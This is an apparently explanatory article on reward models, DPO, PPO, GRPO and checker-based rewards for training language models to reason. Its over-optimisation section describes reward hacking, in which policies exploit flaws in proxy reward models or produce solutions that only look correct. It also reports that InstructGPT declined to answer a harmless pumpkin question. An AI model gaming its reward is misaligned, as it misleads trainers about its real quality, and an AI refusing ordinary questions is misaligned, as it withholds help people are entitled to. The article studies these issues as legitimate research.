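# Reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO) for training language models to reason

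## What reasoning post-training changes in a model

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model, a neural network, learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words of web pages, books and code. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Reasoning post-training is the part of this second stage that focuses on problems with several steps, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer.

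Most of this work uses reward models or direct preference optimisation (DPO). A reward model is a separate model trained to score solutions, and training then reinforces the solutions that score well. DPO trains directly on pairs of better and worse solutions, without a reward model. Developers often use both methods, and *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model was trained on, describes modern recipes as a mix of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For problems with a known answer, a simple program that checks the answer now does much of the scoring that a reward model used to do.

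### The model as a probability distribution

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Drawing one, appending it and repeating the process yields a full response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses. Reinforcement learning has a name for such a distribution, the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

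$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The logarithm turns a product into a sum. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.36 and log-probability −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02. A trace of a thousand tokens at 0.9 each has a log-probability of about −105, so any particular trace is extremely unlikely. Training depends on comparing the log-probabilities of two responses under one model, or of one response under two models.

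Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given responses token by token. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert writes the loss as the negative of the sum above, taken over the demonstrations. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this loss gives every token of a demonstration the same weight. The model is therefore trained to imitate an arithmetic error as strongly as the correct line beside it, and the loss contains no examples of what to avoid. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports, from earlier studies, that SFT often makes a model's behaviour less varied and fits it to surface patterns.

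SFT also needs good solutions from people or a stronger model. The training that follows can use the model's own attempts, as long as there is a way to judge them.

### One problem and the signals it can give

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) use the following problem in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? Here are three traces.

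- Trace A: 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, and 6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days. Answer: 12.
- Trace B: 3 + 2 = 5 masks a day, and 5 × 2 = 10 masks in two days. Answer: 10.
- Trace C: 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. "There are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12. Answer: 12.

Trace C condenses a real model output from the paper; A and B are made up for comparison.

A person who compares A with B will mark A as chosen and B as rejected, which produces one preference pair. The pair records only the order, not how much better A is or that B went wrong at the plus sign. A careful reader prefers A to C, but a hurried reader who looks only at the last line has no reason to prefer either.

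A reward model assigns a score to each trace, say 2.1 to A, −0.3 to B and 1.6 to C. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about preferences, the probability that a judge prefers one trace to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. A therefore has a 92% chance of being preferred to B, from a difference of 2.4, and a 62% chance of being preferred to C, from a difference of 0.5. These scores can express degrees of preference, but they come from a learned model and can be wrong.

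A checker is a fixed program that decides whether a response is correct. Here it extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 12, so it returns 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* explains that the usual checker for code runs unit tests, so a function for Fibonacci numbers earns 1 if it returns the right value for every test input and 0 otherwise. Many papers call a checker a "verifier", but others use that word for a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning that uses a checker's results as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

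A checker ignores style, but it can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key contains an error. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that much later work relies on. In one of the three samples they print, a party has 36 cans of soda, and three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That leaves 14 cans, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11. A checker with that key would give a perfect trace a 0. Such cases are rare, since Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the problems contain breaking errors.

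### Why reasoning is unlike tone or helpfulness

The main advantage of training on mathematics and programming is that answers can be labelled easily and consistently. For example, a line of code can confirm that the sum of the primes below 20 is 77. Nobody can write a program that decides whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and helpful, so that judgement requires learned preferences, as Lambert notes.

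Length has the opposite effect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) observes that one logical error can derail a much larger solution. If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time and nothing repairs a mistake, a trace of 100 steps is free of error only 37% of the time. A clumsy sentence in a polite reply does far less damage. The 37% figure is too low for current models, however, because they can repair some of their mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that language models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, but *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that was trained to find and repair flaws in its own proofs before finishing them. Even so, a single verdict on a long trace does not show which step was responsible for it.

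Another problem, as in Trace C, is that a right answer can follow from wrong steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that finds x = −5 instead of 5, but still answers correctly because the question asks only for |x|. In other cases, the model writes the correct expression after several confused steps, without deriving it. These are the "miracle steps" of the title.

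Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions line by line. They found flawed traces behind correct answers in every model and dataset they tried, more often on harder problems, but did not test models trained to produce long traces. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 154 solutions in which three newer frontier models had answered hard physics questions correctly, and found a reasoning error in 24. They marked the first false step in a solution without judging whether the answer depended on it, so the count does not measure how often a strong model is right by luck.

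One concern in training is that a reward on the final answer reinforces whatever preceded it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that, among responses with correct answers, reasoning quality was lower on problems the model had rarely solved at the start, and that it stayed low through training on the hardest-to-learn problems. A language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the reasoning, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a similar result for models that handle images as well as text. RLVR raised the share of correct answers but did not change the share that were both correct and backed by consistent reasoning. Some tasks, such as writing a proof, have no final answer to match, and Shao and colleagues give this as a reason to train a model to judge proofs instead.

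### The objective behind both routes

Reward-model training and DPO start from the same mathematical aim, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average of $r$ over the policy's responses to prompts $x$ from a dataset. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the one SFT produced. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance as the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy often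 produces responses that the reference model considers very unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Take the face-mask problem with a checker's reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 30% of the time and training lifts this to 90%, scaling all correct responses up and all incorrect ones down in proportion. The expected reward rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and the divergence comes to

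$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7}\approx 0.79.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.08 and the objective is 0.82, well above the reference model's 0.3. With $\beta=1$ the objective falls to 0.11, below the reference model's score, so an optimiser would make a smaller change.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising a policy that drifts from the reference model. First, a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, so a policy that drifts far can get high scores for bad responses. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Only the second reason applies fully when a checker replaces the reward model, because a checker applies the same rule however far the policy drifts. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues accordingly write the objective with $\beta\ge 0$, which allows a penalty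 of zero.

### Three choices that the names run together

Comparing reward models with DPO involves at least three separate choices about the training method. The reward can come from outside the policy or be implicit in the policy's own probabilities, as in DPO. Training can be online, on responses sampled from the current policy, or offline, on a dataset fixed beforehand. The labels that separate good responses from bad ones can come from people, another model or a checker.

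| Method | Where the reward sits | Responses used in training | Usual source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Separate reward model | Online: fresh samples from the policy | People |
| Plain DPO | Implicit in the policy | Offline: a fixed set of pairs | People in the original design; a model or checker can also supply them |
| Iterative DPO | Implicit in the policy | New pairs from the latest model before each round | Often a reward model or a checker |
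| RLVR | Separate, but a fixed program and not a learned model | Online: fresh samples from the policy | Checker |

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system, combined SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning in a recipe that became the template for the field. Iterative DPO falls between online and offline methods because its preference pairs are up to date when a round begins but become outdated as the model trains. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues group it with on-policy methods, which learn from the model's own current responses.

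Many comparisons are hard to interpret because the methods differ in more than one column of the table. InstructGPT and plain DPO differ in two columns even when both learn from people, and RLVR differs from plain DPO on human pairs in all three. If RLVR does better at mathematics, the cause could be the checker's labels, the fresh samples or the explicit reward. Lambert says that reinforcement learning generally gives better final performance but that the evidence is mixed.

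### Measuring the change

Researchers report results in four main ways. Pass@1, or single-sample accuracy, is the chance that one response has the correct answer. Majority voting samples many responses and returns the most common final answer. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k responses is correct. Best-of-N samples N responses and returns the one that a reward model or other scorer ranks highest.

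Suppose five attempts at the face-mask problem give 12, 10, 10, 12 and 10, and the correct answer is 12. The estimated one-sample accuracy is 40%. Majority voting returns 10 and fails. Pass@5 counts a success because at least one attempt is correct. Best-of-5 succeeds if the scorer ranks one of the two correct attempts first.

Training can improve one of these measures while worsening the other. When Cobbe and colleagues kept fine-tuning a model on the same GSM8K solutions, its one-sample accuracy continued to improve, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts dropped sharply because the policy had concentrated its probability on fewer solutions.

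RLVR may have a milder effect. According to the sharpening account, the pretrained model can already solve the problems occasionally, and training makes it more likely to take its best reasoning paths. This is arithmetically plausible, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Raising the 5% to 60% therefore greatly improves one-sample accuracy but barely changes pass@100. The reward also fits this account, because if every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the checker returns only zeros and there is no correct response to reinforce.

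Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internal activations of a one-billion-parameter model at 13 training checkpoints. Simple classifiers trained on these activations detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at every checkpoint. A classifier trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones did well at the final answer token but little better than chance on the reasoning steps. These results fit sharpening, but they come from one very small model on school arithmetic, and larger training runs could give different results.

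A model's high pass@k before reasoning post-training is also weaker evidence of hidden ability than it seems. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that pass@N counts far more correct answers reached through flawed reasoning than best-of-N does, and that much of its apparent lead over best-of-N disappears once people read the steps.

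## Training a reward model on comparisons and optimising against it

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained language model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They applied SFT, trained a reward model, and then used reinforcement learning to optimise against it.

The training was meant to improve instruction following, not reasoning. About 46% of the prompts asked for open-ended text such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11% asked for ideas. The researchers' list of prompt categories does not include mathematics, and they generally told labellers to skip tasks that required expertise the labellers lacked.

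### Demonstrations and rankings

A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 12,700 training prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 passes through the data. The model began to overfit after one pass, judging by its loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes still improved people's ratings of its responses.

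The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 other prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Ranking nine responses takes much less work than judging 36 pairs separately.

The pairs from one ranking overlap, however, since each response appears in $K-1$ of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt in one training item, so the model scored each response once and learned from all the comparisons together.

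All InstructGPT policies were trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. It was a GPT-3 model with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of a probability for each possible next token. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have fit the comparisons better, but its training was unstable and reinforcement learning with it would have required far more compute.

The labels were noisy. Two labellers agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted preferences with 72% accuracy for the labellers it had learned from and 70% for labellers left out of its training.

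### The Bradley–Terry loss

The reward model has to turn these choices into scores. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the usual method from a model of noisy judgement. Suppose that a judge who reads response $y$ to prompt $x$ perceives its quality as $r(x,y)+\epsilon$, where $r$ is a fixed score and $\epsilon$ is random noise, independent for each response. The judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ whenever

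$$r(x,y_w)+\epsilon_w > r(x,y_l)+\epsilon_l,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \epsilon_l-\epsilon_w < r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the difference between two draws follows a logistic distribution. This gives the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns this into a loss to minimise:

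$$\mathcal L(r)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected response 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so the model puts the probability of the labeller's choice at $1/(1+e^{-1.5})\approx 0.82$. The loss is then $-\ln 0.82\approx 0.20$. If the labeller had made the opposite choice, the same scores would give a loss of $-\ln 0.18\approx 1.70$. The size of the loss gradient for each score is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the wrong order (0.18 in the first case, 0.82 in the second), so training changes the scores most when that probability is high.

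The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant that made the labellers' demonstrations score zero on average. The constant could also differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, so a solution that scores 2.0 on an easy problem is not necessarily better than one that scores 1.0 on a hard problem.

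The noise assumption matters for reasoning because random slips average out over many labels, but a mistake that most labellers share does not. If labellers tend to overlook a false step in reasoning that reaches a correct answer, as in Trace C of the face-mask problem, the reward model learns not to penalise it.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the last step, the policy answers about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scores the answers, with no further human labels. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt, one response and one score. They applied the KL penalty at each token, subtracting $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. They added the reward model's score at the final token. With their $\beta$ of 0.02, the total penalty is 1.0 for a response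 whose log-probability is 50 higher under the policy than under the reference model.

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, divides the credit for each score among the tokens using a second network, the value model. This model uses the prompt and the response so far to predict how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the value model had predicted. The simplest estimate, ignoring the penalty, is the change in the prediction from before the token to after it. If the value model predicts a reward of 0.6 just before the tokens in Trace B that add 3 and 2 instead of multiplying them, and 0.1 just after, those tokens have an advantage of −0.5. In practice, PPO combines such estimates with the reward the response actually received, because the value model can be wrong.

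PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It also limits the size of each change, since a batch of responses is a reliable guide only to policies close to the one that produced it. For each token PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

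where $A_t$ is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it.

InstructGPT used $\varepsilon=0.2$. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 at sampling. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.36 and is flat above that, so the token then contributes no gradient. If its advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.24. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient nonzero when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, for example when the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.20.

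Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses into eight parts and updated the policy once on each part. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within each batch, and the KL penalty limits its drift over the whole run.

The method needs a lot of memory. For the largest InstructGPT model, it used a policy and a reference model of 175 billion parameters each, plus a reward model and a value model of 6 billion each.

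### InstructGPT's gains and losses

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

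The same training lowered scores on several academic benchmarks. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This added one term to the KL-penalised objective,

$$\gamma\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

with $\gamma=27.8$ and eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models.

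| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, counting and arithmetic over a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP with solved examples in the prompt (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

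DROP is the closest of these to a reasoning test. Without solved examples in the prompt, most of the fall in score had already happened by the end of SFT. With solved examples, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3, and the score fell only under PPO. The comparison is not exact, because PPO started from a separate SFT model that had trained for fewer passes over the data.

Mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the lost performance on most of these tests, but strengthening the KL penalty instead did not work as well. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply.

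The models also learned habits from the labels. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and declined to predict what would happen to a pumpkin if a cannonball were fired at it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they told labellers to reward humility, a preference that the policy then learned through the reward model.

### Replacing the value model with a group of samples

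On reasoning problems, a value model has to predict from a half-finished solution whether the answer will be right, which can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. GRPO, an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each of them and uses the group's average as the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

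Every token in response $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$, and training updates the policy using the same clipped ratio as PPO. The scores can come from a reward model or a checker. Training for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, mainly used checkers for problems with known answers.

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and a checker marks two of the answers correct. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward gives each correct response an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one −0.25. The advantages therefore total 1.5 for the two correct responses and −1.5 for the six incorrect ones. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.43, changes the individual advantages to 1.73 and −0.58.

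Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives extra weight to problems that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is 0.88 before the division and 2.65 after it. Some later versions of GRPO leave the division out for this reason.

Comparing only responses to the same prompt suits Bradley–Terry scores, because any constant the reward model adds for that prompt cancels out. However, a group with identical rewards provides no training signal. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer, and all their advantages are zero.

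GRPO also does not locate errors within a response. If Trace C is among the correct responses, GRPO reinforces its false line about the number of days in a day as strongly as its correct multiplication. A value model might not help, because that line did not make the final answer less likely to be right. Reward models that score individual steps address this problem directly.

### When the score rises and quality falls

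PPO and GRPO both push the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far they could optimise a policy this way before true quality declined. Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use to train the policy.

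They optimised in two ways, by PPO without a KL penalty and by best-of-$n$ sampling with the proxy as the scorer. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold score well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

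The coefficient $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the damage that accumulates with distance. Each method has its own values.

With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$. The divergence of best-of-$n$ from the starting policy is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so this peak corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt. With 22,000 samples, $d$ reaches 3 and the gold score falls to 1.20, although the winning response's proxy score is still rising.

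Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies did better, mainly because $b$ fell smoothly as their size grew. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

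Two mechanisms probably contribute. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for high noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. This explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but not why it falls, because true quality would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy scores them higher even where extra length no longer helps.

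In this experiment, the KL penalty slowed the policy's divergence from the initial model but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping the run early. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, got their best human ratings with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.02 and poor ones with no penalty. The two findings are compatible, since slowing the policy helps when a run of fixed length would otherwise go past the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

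Another possible remedy is to collect fresh labels during training. If the policy covers the same distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the fitted curve implies an extra gold reward of $b\,d\ln k$. This extrapolation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round. The experiment also leaves out human labelling errors, because the gold model is right by definition. Human labellers can prefer a solution that only looks correct, and a policy trained on their labels can exploit that as well.

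Later work has examined the role of data more closely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;D)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $D$ is the permitted KL divergence. They treat the quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve. With $M$ comparisons it is possible to compare about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses with one another in every combination and so find the best of them. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly. Beyond a divergence of about $\log M$, the policy has used up what the comparisons can tell it and further movement risks over-optimisation.

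Their experiments resemble those of Gao and colleagues but use newer models. The proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300,000 labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a curve proportional to $M$ explained 57%. A plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy but worse for the larger ones. On the fitted curve, the peak gold score rises slightly more between 3,000 and 30,000 comparisons than between 30,000 and 300,000.

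The shape persisted when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. But they only selected or reweighted existing responses, and have not tested the law on trained policies or human labels.

Combining several reward models can help, because a response that exploits a flaw in one may score badly with the others. This only partly solves the problem, since the models can share flaws. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues with the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" in its title, referring to such ensembles. Aouad and colleagues also cite evidence of the same rise and fall under methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model.

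### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Over-optimisation makes accuracy look like the quality to aim for in a reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that it is not enough. They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, and it can cover responses that the policy almost never writes. Their second measure, reward variance, is the variance of the score over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

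$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose a policy gives a correct solution 49.95% of the time, a plausible but wrong one equally often, and gibberish in the remaining 0.1% of cases. One reward model scores these responses 0.51, 0.49 and −1. It ranks all three correctly, but the variance of its scores under this policy is only about 0.002 because it scores the two common responses almost the same. Another reward model scores them 1, −1 and 0. It ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly, placing gibberish above the plausible mistake, but its variance is about 1. The less accurate model is more useful for training here, because moving probability from the wrong solution to the right one raises the expected reward by 2 per unit of probability, compared with 0.02 for the accurate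 model.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The slowdown affects true quality as much as the reward model's score. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the gradient cannot grow quickly because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with it.

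In a simplified setting where each whole response has its own adjustable parameter, they also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, while some almost entirely inaccurate one improves it faster. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, which real training does not have. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some of these experiments, a proxy with higher variance trained the policy better than the true reward did.

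Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one policy can be nearly useless for training another. Ranking reward models by accuracy alone cannot show this difference.

The same limit applies to checkers. The rewards from a checker that never makes a mistake have variance $p(1-p)$ on a problem the policy solves with probability $p$, which is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.001 when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

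## Reward models that judge answers, steps and arguments

A reward model can score a solution without being given the correct answer, which a checker needs. In mathematics, it can learn to do this from a checker's results instead of people's preferences. Developers use reward models to select among sampled solutions or to supply the reward in training. Training demands more of a reward model because the policy changes in response to its scores.

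### Scoring the whole solution

When Cobbe and colleagues introduced the GSM8K dataset, they also trained outcome reward models, which they called verifiers. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the dataset's written solutions for two passes and then sampled 100 new solutions to each training problem. A checker labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and a separate GPT-3 model learned to predict the label.

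These labels are absolute, so training does not need the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model outputs a probability $p$ that the solution is correct, and the usual loss is

$$-\big[c\log p+(1-c)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A prediction of 0.8 costs 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error, but found that the choice made almost no difference. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these probabilities are comparable between problems, so a system can decline to answer when even its best candidate scores badly.

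The reward model predicted whether a solution would be correct after every token, not just at the end. It learned more slowly this way but became more accurate, perhaps because it had to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising answers. When there were few training problems, it memorised them anyway, and choosing the solution it scored highest did not help. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter policy using the highest-scoring of 100 solutions slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter policy that wrote only one.

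Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to 400 and then declined, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly. A large policy with a small reward model did much better than a small policy with a large reward model. Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the reward model may rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly.

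Its labels have the same blind spot as the checker, so Trace C of the face-mask problem counts as fully correct, false line included.

### People's labels for each step

Labels for individual steps can mark a false line in a solution. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared step labels with final-answer labels on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators read each solution next to the reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. After cleaning, the process reward model's training set had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels. The outcome reward model learned from 96 solutions per problem, labelled only by their final answers.

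At test time the policy generated 96 solutions to each problem. The reward model's scores weighted a vote on the final answer, and the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer became the response. Some policies were also trained with expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the best and fine-tunes on them. With the process reward model, this selection happened at each step. The policy generated 96 candidates for the next step and continued from the highest-scoring one.

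The trace error below is the share of solutions with a correct final answer in which human raters found at least one wrong step. "Prompted" policies started from a pretrained model with five solved examples in its prompt, rather than from an SFT model.

| Policy training | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
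| SFT | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Prompted, then reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted, then reinforcement on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement on process scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The process reward model was barely better than the outcome reward model for either selection or training. However, training against the outcome reward model produced far fewer flawed traces than training directly on final answers, even though the reward model had also learned from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions after each step matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They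 suspect the model learned to recognise sound steps because that is easier than working out the final answer.

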